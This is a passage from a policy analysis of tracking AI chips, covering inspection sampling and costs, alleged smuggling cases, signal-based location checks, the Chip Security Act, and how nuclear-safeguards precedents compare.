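In his final appendix, Baker considers whether chip inspections would cost more than nuclear ones. He assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and that inspectors want a 90 percent chance of finding it in a world with 2.5 billion AI chips. They would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. By his estimate, the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items annually.

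Baker also estimates the cost of interruptions. If each examination put 100 chips out of use for a day, and AI chips produced the world's entire output, inspections would cost 0.006 percent of that output. He puts the equivalent for nuclear power at 0.002 percent, assuming inspections shut each plant for two days a year. He calls these calculations extremely rough and deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions about chips.

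The actual stock is far below 2.5 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a higher Epoch AI figure of 20.2 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 of them. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and it does not subtract retired chips.

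With 20.2 million chips, Baker's thresholds would require only about 460 to 4,650 checks a year. Those thresholds now look too lenient, because he based them partly on a model that Google trained on 6,000 chips over two months, and newer chips do much more work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips for multiple months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says a cheater could combine sites of perhaps 5,000 chips into one large training run.

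The table below assumes 20.2 million physical chips, an inspection round every three months with a 90 percent chance of detection in each round, and Shavit's figure of 1,000 checks per inspector per year.

| Missing chips to detect | Checks per round | Checks per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 464 | 1,860 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 4,650 | 18,600 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 46,500 | 186,000 | 186 |
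| 16 | 2.9 million | 11.6 million | 11,600 |

The last row uses the registration threshold for clusters in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. Sampling can't enforce a limit that low. Detecting that 1,000 chips are missing looks feasible. If they stayed missing for six months, inspectors would have a 99 percent chance of noticing over two rounds.

### The bill

If each inspector costs $500,000 a year, including travel, equipment and support staff, the 186 inspectors would cost $93 million a year. Interruptions could cost more. If every check idled 100 chips for a day, as Baker assumes, owners would lose 18.6 million chip-days a year. A $30,000 chip written off over five years costs about $16 a day, so the loss would be about $300 million a year. That is about 0.0003 percent of world output, well below Baker's figure for nuclear power. The loss would fall sharply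 if inspectors queried most chips while they were running and shut down only a few for a physical examination.

Monitoring the factories would add to this. The 1997 study of the Pantex plant estimated that portal and perimeter monitoring would cost $5.5 million a year, or about $11 million in today's money. At that price, monitoring twenty chip plants would cost about $220 million a year, not counting the packaging plants. This brings the total to around $620 million a year, or $31 per chip.

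The workload would be similar to that of nuclear safeguards. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 locations in 2024, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. With about 280 inspectors, that is roughly 50 days each. A chip inspector on the same schedule would have to check 20 chips a day to reach 1,000 a year, and at that rate the 186,000 checks would take 9,300 field days. If the chips were spread over 1,000 large data centers, inspectors would have to visit nearly every site in every round, or about 4,000 visits a year.

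The chip scheme would probably cost more than nuclear safeguards. The EU said that €124.2 million in unpaid contributions was nearly a third of the IAEA's regular budget for 2025, which implies a total of somewhat more than €370 million. Verification is only one of the six major programs it funds, although some states also make voluntary contributions.

The scheme would still be cheap compared with the chips. At $30,000 each, 20.2 million chips are worth about $606 billion, so $620 million a year is about 0.1 percent of their value, or 0.5 percent over five years. Fetter and Garwin's guideline of spending a few percent of an item's price on tags would allow far more. Three percent is $900 per chip, enough for a particle tag, a share of a sealed case and much else. It would also cover an instrumented fence, which they estimated at about $1 million per kilometer in 1989. Two kilometers of fence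 around a site with 10,000 chips might now cost $5 million, less than 2 percent of the chips' value.

Staffing may become a bigger constraint than money. World AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. If the number of chips grew as fast, it would reach Baker's 2.5 billion in about four years, though it should grow more slowly because each new chip is also more powerful. Finding 1,000 missing chips in a stock of that size would take about 23,000 inspectors. The cost per chip would stay roughly the same, since inspectors would still check just under 1 percent of the stock each year. A smaller staff would have to query most chips remotely and visit only where replies were late or missing. The system would then depend more on device keys that a state might be able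 to extract.

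## Would custody have caught the smuggling of recent years?

Hardly anyone checks where an AI chip goes after it reaches a buyer in a third country, and smugglers have used this gap to get around American restrictions on sales to China. Court cases and investigations, the closest thing yet to a test of chip custody, describe where chips disappeared and how buyers allegedly fooled the few checks that took place.

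### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most widely quoted estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) attributes it to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives a range from tens of thousands to one million, depending on the model's assumptions.

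Newer estimates are larger but no more precise. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together. The blog post *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) gives Epoch AI's range as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with chipbriefing's figure of 1.16 million H100-equivalents for everything Chinese companies held at that date, unless chipbriefing left out many smuggled chips. For 2026, the Institute for Progress, another think tank, assumed that smugglers would take 4 percent of the chips American companies planned to produce, or 276,000, according to Expansión.

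Feldgoise explains that the estimates vary so much because nobody knows what share of the trade has been exposed. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the total. If those schemes had moved 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 with half the trade hidden and a million with 90 percent hidden.

Inspectors could easily have found gaps of this size by random sampling if there had been a registry of chips, but none existed. If 4 percent of the chips on a registry were missing, inspectors who checked 74 random entries would have a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one chip was missing.

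### Replica servers in a warehouse

The best-documented case became public in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The charges are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan. After delivery, a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

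The department doesn't give the number of chips. At $30,000 per chip, and ignoring the cost of the rest of each server, $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000 chips. A single scheme could therefore account for a large part of the estimated trade.

Two of the defendants worked for the server builder Supermicro, one as a co-founder and senior vice president, and the third was an outside broker. According to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company is not a defendant.

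Custody ended at delivery. The manufacturer no longer controlled the servers, and nobody else had started to monitor them, so the buyer could repack them unnoticed. The same kind of handover defeated the inspectors in the NuDiVe exercise, but the servers went unmonitored for months.

The defendants allegedly used deception to get past three sets of checks. They satisfied the manufacturer's internal approval process with false documents. For the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, they filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas, part of a stock of thousands. They then prepared some of the same replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment, dates this inspection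 to December 2025.

Any of several custody measures should have exposed the replicas. The simplest would have been to pick a server at random, disconnect it from any network and query its device keys, which a replica doesn't have. If thousands of the real servers had already left, checking one or two would probably have been enough. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so the auditor would have had to bring a power supply or have the server moved to a room with one.

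Seals would have worked too, even without power. The buyer claimed to be storing the servers, so any seals applied at the factory should still have been closed. Someone with a hair dryer can move a sticker but can't reproduce the cut fibers of a Cobra seal that way. Surveillance cameras also recorded the broker and an associate preparing the replicas. The recording would have been a custody measure if inspectors had been entitled to review it before their visit.

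The allegations about insiders are a bigger problem. When the manufacturer's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, the two employees allegedly had the holds lifted, managed access during the audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-center space, according to Nonpro Archive. A custody scheme run by the exporter would have given those employees more records to falsify. Nuclear inspectors may let operators attach seals, but they check the seals themselves. If the allegations are true, chip inspectors would need the same independence, even if their only aim were to enforce export controls.

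### Chips that left by other routes

The Houston company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export roughly 5,000 H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, they used falsified shipping records, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the operation. The route began in the United States, so custody that started with an export license would have missed it. A registry that began at the factory would have listed the company as the holder of several thousand chips, and a visit or a recall would have shown that they were gone.

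On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China under paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). The servers were allegedly diverted during freight, so an arrival deadline would have triggered an alarm when nobody in Malaysia registered them. If the Malaysian buyer was part of the scheme and falsely reported that the servers had arrived, inspectors would also have needed to query the chips at the destination.

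Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a report by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that studies trade records. The group traced $13.4 million of restricted chips through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025. Some went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where chip-testing plants make such shipments look legitimate, and some of the supposedly tested chips continued to Hong Kong. A registry could record a trip for testing as a loan with a return date, so a chip that didn't come back would stand out. C4ADS found that the largest share of the trade ran through shell companies with hidden owners.

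The hardest case for custody is Huawei, which allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the chipmaker TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If a front company orders a chip of its own design, the factory may not recognize it as one that needs tracking. Seals and keys can't help if the declaration gives the wrong customer or the wrong kind of chip. TSMC would have had to find out who was really ordering.

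Renting chips abroad also gets around the controls, without any diversion. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented computing supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. An inspector in a Malaysian data center that rents to a Chinese company would find every chip in place with its seals intact.

Traces left in AI models can't settle which route their developers used. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue reported that the published parameters of six Chinese models carried patterns from the random numbers that set their starting values. The patterns depend on the type of processor that generated the numbers. According to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, Depue exactly reproduced 445 rows of one model's starting values on an Nvidia B300, a Blackwell chip whose export to China the US restricts. An H100 did not produce a match. This is good evidence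 about the type of chip, but the chip could have been in a rented server in Johor.

### How signal-based location checks work

Most American policy on chip tracking favors a method that needs no inspectors. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, queries a running chip's device key and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

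maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometers. Cables don't run straight and routers add delay, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is, even when no one is cheating. A cheat can also easily slow a reply down, so a slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away. But a cheat can hardly speed a reply up, which makes a quick one strong evidence that the chip is nearby.

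The method's usefulness depends on geography. The Chinese mainland is about 2,200 kilometers from Singapore at its nearest point, so no chip there could answer a landmark in Singapore through fiber in under 22 milliseconds. Even a loose time limit can therefore distinguish a chip in Johor from one in Shenzhen. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and a small delay in the chip or a router could push the reply past that limit.

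*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the general problem of locating any chip from the narrower one of showing that a chip is not in a restricted country, and judges the narrower problem ready for a practical solution. Satellite navigation can locate a chip to within about 3 meters in good conditions, but someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment, and the signals may not reach the inside of a data center.

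The regulator also has to choose what signal speed to assume. If ordinary internet traffic covers half the distance that light in fiber could in the same time, a regulator might take a 20-millisecond reply to mean that a chip is within 1,000 kilometers. A smuggler with a private fiber line could then be almost 2,000 kilometers away and still pass. Assuming the speed of light in fiber avoids this problem but makes every circle larger. IAPS expects that moderately or highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate the checks, though it doubts that most smugglers would try.

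### Costs and demonstrations

IAPS estimates that a software-only system to catch smuggling would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. At that price, $1 million would pay for about 13 landmarks for three years, so the first estimate must be for a small network or one that uses borrowed servers. Both estimates are far below the $620 million a year that factory monitoring and worldwide inspections might cost.

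Transformer also reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s, with Google's cloud servers as landmarks. The demonstration showed that the signing and timing work on chips already in use, but it did not test the method against an opponent trying to cheat.

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-based checks met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and according to Tavenner, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-based checks. Feldgoise still recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

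Mail-in inspections were not secure enough, which is a reason against recalling chips at random from scattered owners. An owner could cheat by sending in a different chip with a copied serial number, so inspectors would need to check the device key and particle tag of every recalled chip.

### What silence can mean

A signal-based check can't locate a chip that is switched off, packed in a crate, broken or cut off from the internet. A smuggler's customer can also block the landmark's messages, and the chip will keep computing.

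A regulator that treated every chip sending no signal as suspicious would flag a great many that are silent for good reasons. The Institute for Progress expected smugglers to take 276,000 chips in 2026, which implies planned production of about 6.9 million. If each chip spent two months between the factory and its first start-up, about 1.15 million would be silent at any moment, about four times the number smugglers were expected to take in the whole year.

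Chips can also sit in storage for much longer. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to mainland China. A landmark can't detect chips that are still in their boxes, and even if these were running, it couldn't easily distinguish Hong Kong from neighboring Shenzhen, on the mainland. Inspectors could seal and sample the cases, which would number about 18,750 at 32 chips each.

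A signal-based check in the summer of 2025 would have found the missing servers silent or far away. Silence would have been a useful lead, but the buyer could have explained it by saying the servers were still in the warehouse, where replicas stood in for them. An inspector would still have had to go to the warehouse and query a server.

Neither location tracking nor chain of custody shows who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises this objection to location tracking, giving the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection supports separate checks on cloud customers, but it isn't a reason to leave smuggled chips unaccounted for.

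### Which method suits which stage

The table compares the two methods along a chip's route. The comparison is an inference from the evidence above, since nobody appears to have tried both on the same shipment.

| Stage | Signal-based check | Custody measures | Which is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | No use until the chip has a key and runs | Wafer and scrap counts, registration of keys | Custody |
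| Freight | Blind | Seals, open trackers, arrival deadlines | Custody |
| Warehouse | Blind | Seals, cameras, key queries on a sample | Custody |
| First start-up | Confirms the region quickly | Confirms the building and rack | Both, with the signal as a routine check |
| Normal use | Can run daily, flags distant moves and silence | Visits, rack seals | Signal first, visits for doubtful cases |
| Repair | Shows when a chip went silent | Particle tag shows whether a dead chip is the right one | Custody |
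| Resale | Flags a move to a distant region | Record and inspection of the new owner | Both |
| Elimination | Can't distinguish destruction from disconnection | Watched destruction | Custody |

Signals work best while a chip is running in a data center, which is the longest stage and the one where inspections would interrupt the most work. Most documented diversions happened earlier, during freight or soon after delivery. A regulator that relied only on signals would often learn that a chip had not appeared, and then have to work out when and where it went missing.

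The cheapest combination for an export regulator may be to require every chip to respond to a landmark near its declared destination within a fixed period after delivery. A buyer who needed more time would have to keep the servers in their sealed cases and accept a visit. Inspectors could then concentrate on the much smaller number of chips that had not responded. Under a treaty, a state might extract device keys and use them in decoys near a landmark, so even chips that responded on time would need occasional physical checks.

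### Near-term checks

Avellar and Grunewald set out a similar sequence in their 2026 list of checks the United States could introduce within about a year. Signal-based checks would come first, and an anomaly would trigger a video or on-site inspection. They reserve routine site visits for high-risk exports because visits take a lot of labor. Video costs less, but a host can use AI to generate the footage or stage the scene, and a warehouse full of replicas might pass a video inspection.

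Their other checks concern people and companies. Exporters would search corporate filings for hidden owners and compare a buyer's declared use with its actual business. These checks would address the shell companies, which seals and signals can't identify. But they happen mainly before the sale and can't replace monitoring afterwards.

Avellar and Grunewald would let the Commerce Department, the exporter or an accredited outside auditor do the checks. The department's export bureau is short of money and relies on outdated technology, and no system for accrediting auditors exists yet. The allegations about a friendly auditor suggest that this system should be set up early, and that the exporter's sales staff shouldn't choose the auditor or control access to the site.

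### Industry's position and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's public position on chip diversion has changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. In October 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the company called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. In early December, CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) linked to reports that Huang had acknowledged that some chips reached China.

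Nvidia's position on tracking has changed too. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that they could track the chips. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine.

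The industry objected to the Chip Security Act over privacy as well as feasibility. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade body ITI warned that the bill's mention of "workload verification methods" would make foreign customers worry about privacy. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that signal-based checks reveal only a chip's approximate region, not what it is computing.

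Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which uses the certificate built into each chip during manufacture. According to CafeF, the software collects readings such as power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs them with that certificate and sends them to Nvidia's servers, so that Nvidia and the Commerce Department can compare the result with the export license. CSET's criticism of inventory software may apply here, depending on how well Nvidia protects the delay measurements. The requirement also might not have covered the buyer in the March case, which allegedly only had to look like a company with servers in storage.

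The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. The bill introduced in May 2025 set a 180-day deadline for implementation, and the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 allows a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), written by a layperson, points out that on-site audits are only one of about four options in that version, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. The text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows the date of an audit has time to prepare, as the defendants in the March case allegedly did.

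The March version applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it wouldn't require anyone to monitor chips sold within the United States, such as those Hao Global shipped from Texas, until someone declared them for export.

The bill has since advanced quickly. In November 2026 Huang resigned for 11 days after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that US authorities are investigating over alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. On December 3 the last of the congressional leaders approved attaching the bill to the annual defense package, which Eastland reports Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland also reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips.

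Either mechanism would help officials find diverted chips, but neither would stop the chips from working. Foster says he will propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced processor to verify a license before it connects. A smuggler could no longer hide a chip by blocking its messages, because the chip wouldn't start without a valid reply. Foreign customers would have to accept hardware that someone else can switch off. Nvidia has publicly opposed such hardware, and Chinese regulators already suspect that its chips can be switched off this way.

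## Where does the comparison between warheads and chips break down?

The laboratories designed warhead custody methods for objects that a government owns, guards and never sells. AI chips are commercial products that companies buy, rent out and resell. Some of these differences make custody easier, but others create problems that seals and tags cannot solve.

### Differences that help and differences that hurt

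The nuclear states have roughly 12,000 warheads between them, while there are about 20 million AI chips. Tracking that many chips is less difficult than it seems, because a single missing warhead would be a disaster and a single missing chip hardly matters. To have a 90 percent chance of noticing that one warhead is missing from a stock of 1,000, inspectors would have to check 900. For the same chance of noticing that 10,000 AI chips are missing worldwide, they would have to check only about one in every 4,300. This advantage disappears if inspectors have to detect small thefts.

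Private ownership mostly makes chips harder to track than warheads. A warhead has one owner for life, while a chip may pass from a cloud company to a reseller to an unknown buyer. Civil nuclear power is a better precedent here than warheads. Baker explains that governments require plant operators to keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, which IAEA inspectors then check. AI has no such agency. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) matches 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents, and rates compulsory hardware inventories as low in feasibility because no international body has the power to demand them.

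Companies would also worry about losing ground to their rivals. When states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, those without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased this fear by offering to accept inspections at their own civil plants. A chip treaty that burdened Chinese cloud companies more than American ones, or the reverse, would draw the same complaint.

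Secrecy is easier to manage with chips than with warheads, because anyone with enough money can buy a chip and study its design. The sensitive information is the model and customer data in the chip's memory. Operators may still dislike having inspectors in the building, but Baker notes that states have accepted inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs. He also cites a 1998 IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of confidential information held by inspectors.

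The concentrated supply chain makes chips much easier to track, since advanced chip factories are far less widely spread than uranium sources and processing plants. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. But this concentration favors the United States. The dominant firms are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands, so China would need access to plants in countries mostly friendly to Washington.

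Chips become obsolete quickly, which helps against smugglers more than against states. Plutonium stays usable for decades, while a chip loses commercial value every year. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the performance per watt of new chips rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a chip hidden for five years would use about ten times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. Better algorithms counteract this by letting old chips do more each year.

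The comparison breaks down most over remote use, because a company can use a chip on another continent over the internet, while nobody can use a warhead without having it.

### Where a chip is and what it does

Inspectors who know where a warhead is can verify most of what a treaty requires, because a weapon in a sealed store isn't on a missile. But seals on a rack of chips don't show whether the chips are forecasting the weather, answering customers' questions or training a banned model. They don't reveal who is using the chips either, as the renting of chips abroad has demonstrated.

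Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a state's declarations about its AI chip use are accurate and checking that it has no other large uses. The second requires inspectors to account for the work of every known data center and make sure there are no hidden ones. Custody directly helps inspectors find hidden chips because it ties each chip to a declared site. For checking declared uses and the work of known data centers, inspectors can use it only to decide where to put their instruments.

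Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what they run
- network taps, which would intercept the data that chips exchange
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, so that inspectors can compare them with the declared work
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies.

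They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But they expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. The human layers could be put in place sooner, though their value would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

Monitoring how chips are used also depends on custody. If inspectors put a network tap on a cluster of 1,000 chips and the host moves 100 of them to another building, the tap will accurately record what the other 900 are doing but miss the 100 that were moved.

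Some rules, such as a cap on the number of chips or an order to keep certain chips switched off, can be verified with little more than chain of custody.

### The first inventory

Tracking chips from the factory onward would miss the millions already sold. A treaty would have to begin with a baseline inventory of each state's existing chips and their locations, declared by the state itself. Random sampling would test whether the listed chips exist, but not whether the state had left any out.

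Nuclear inspectors can sometimes use physical evidence to check whether a country's declaration is complete. When the IAEA first inspected North Korea's declared material, it found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. A chip provides no such evidence about other chips, so inspectors would have to compare declarations with manufacturers' records. Subtracting the declared and destroyed chips from the number made would give the number still to find.

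Today's figures would leave the number of untraced chips very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the chips whose owners Epoch AI couldn't name, leaving on the order of a million, enough for 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. But the error in the production estimates could exceed the number left untraced. Inspectors would therefore need the chipmakers' records, which a rival government might not believe.

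Owners of smuggled chips would have to admit to a crime to register them, so a treaty would probably need an amnesty for chips declared before a deadline. After that, any unlisted chip could count as a violation, like an untagged missile in Fetter and Garwin's scheme.

How much the hidden chips matter depends on what the treaty forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set strict caps on training computation, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table shows how quickly a secret cluster could reach three such caps, based on the earlier figure that 3,800 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in a month.

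| Training cap | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 1 day | 3 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 11 days | 1 day |
| 10^27 operations | 3 years | 4 months |

A treaty with a high cap could tolerate some hidden stock, especially if inspectors kept looking for it. Under a low cap, a state could use stock missing from the baseline to break the treaty within days.

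### Finding chips that nobody declared

Baker's hypothetical treaty would be meant to keep chips from reaching undeclared sites, partly through the production monitoring described earlier. It would also include ways to find undeclared sites that already have chips, using satellites and other intelligence, purchase monitoring, human sources, and inspections of suspicious places.

Satellites are best at detecting large data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt data center, with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, sheds its heat through cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the chillers resemble those on a hospital or supermarket. With 100, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. They cite a test in which an image classifier found every data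 center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size.

Those figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. It notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might power a hidden site without the public grid. Others have suggested underwater data centers, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls it unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train frontier models. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

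Purchases can also provide evidence of a hidden data center, which needs power equipment, cooling and networking as well as chips. Procurement records helped the IAEA conclude that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. The nuclear deal with Iran went further by requiring the country to seek approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports.

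People may be the best source of information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that data centers depend on researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might talk. It would also use sting operations against people who trade in untracked chips. It predicts that whistleblowers will come forward, because states would probably only sign such a treaty if many people were already worried about AI.

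A tip or a satellite picture rarely proves anything, so Baker would let inspectors demand access to a suspect building, in what he calls a challenge inspection. The IAEA has a similar right in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a stricter supplementary agreement. Its inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, usually on 24 hours' notice. At places the state hasn't declared, they must start by taking environmental samples. If the state says it can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way.

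These samples are valuable because uranium enrichment scatters particles that can remain after the equipment is gone. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. If a host removed its servers the night before an inspection, the heavy power cables and oversized cooling equipment left behind would look suspicious, but a cryptocurrency mine might need the same things.

### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

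Nuclear inspections have worked much better at declared sites than at finding undeclared ones. In Baker's review, which runs to early 2023, no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But the inspections missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, and part of Iraq's program was in buildings next to declared ones.

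The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. A chip inspectorate would probably also depend on intelligence agencies, which decide what to share.

The negotiators of the original safeguards left this gap partly by choice. According to experts Baker cites, they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most states couldn't build a complete nuclear fuel cycle alone, and believed governments would refuse intrusive searches. Today's confidence that nobody can build a secret chip factory resembles the negotiators' confidence about the fuel cycle. The confidence about chips seems well founded for now, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret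 factories to become feasible if small amounts of computing power become dangerous.

States agreed on the Additional Protocol after the discovery of Iraq's program. Baker knows of no state that tried to build a secret fuel-cycle facility while under the protocol, but only one, Iran, appears to have pursued a weapons program in that time. The protocol therefore has a good record but has rarely been tested. The IAEA can also take years to conclude that a state has no secret nuclear activities. According to its report for 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in force.

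A secret AI project might stay hidden longer than a secret bomb. States that build nuclear weapons usually want others to know, because a weapon can't deter people who don't know it exists, but a state that trained a banned model could benefit from using it secretly.

### When the host is a state

In the smuggling cases, the government wanted to catch the cheats, but under a treaty it might be organizing the cheating and could order its companies to help. The table compares the evidence available in each case, as inferred from the methods discussed so far.

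| Evidence | Against smugglers | Against a state working with its firms |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Forged papers may conflict with other firms' records | The state can make all domestic records agree |
| Device keys | The chipmaker vouches for them | A domestic chipmaker could certify secret chips |
| Electricity records | The utility has no reason to lie | The state may control the utility |
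| Whistleblowers | Police can protect them | Police may arrest them |
| Response to a violation | Seizure and prosecution | Sanctions, or withdrawal from the treaty |

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that enforcement works inside each country and don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The seals and tags would still work against a state if both sides could trust the equipment.

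Inspectors would do best to rely on evidence that the host doesn't control. Krawec attributes the IAEA's effectiveness to constantly comparing three kinds of information: states' own reports, the agency's inspections, and outside material such as news reports and what states say about each other. A government that makes its own records consistent still can't change a foreign supplier's records. Krawec suggests that independent researchers build a public database of AI-related information, including hardware shipments. The IAEA already has a similar internal database for nuclear matters. Software updates it twice a day, and analysts then check it. Researchers could start without any government's permission, though the database would never be complete.

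The closest precedent for great powers inspecting each other is the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow. Across the three treaties with extensive inspections, Baker finds one allegation of serious secret cheating, which concerned a Russian missile banned by the 1987 treaty. The United States made the accusation about five years after Russia began developing the missile. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate, because Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after that. But a secret training run would be harder to detect, because it involves nothing like a missile's flight tests, which radar can pick up, and a five-year delay would matter more because AI advances so quickly.

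Enforcement is another difficulty. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council when it can't verify compliance, even without proof of a violation. The United States and China can both veto action by the council, so a treaty between them would need some other penalty. The most likely penalty is that the other side would stop complying, but it might hesitate to do that over a few thousand missing chips.

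### Optimists and sceptics

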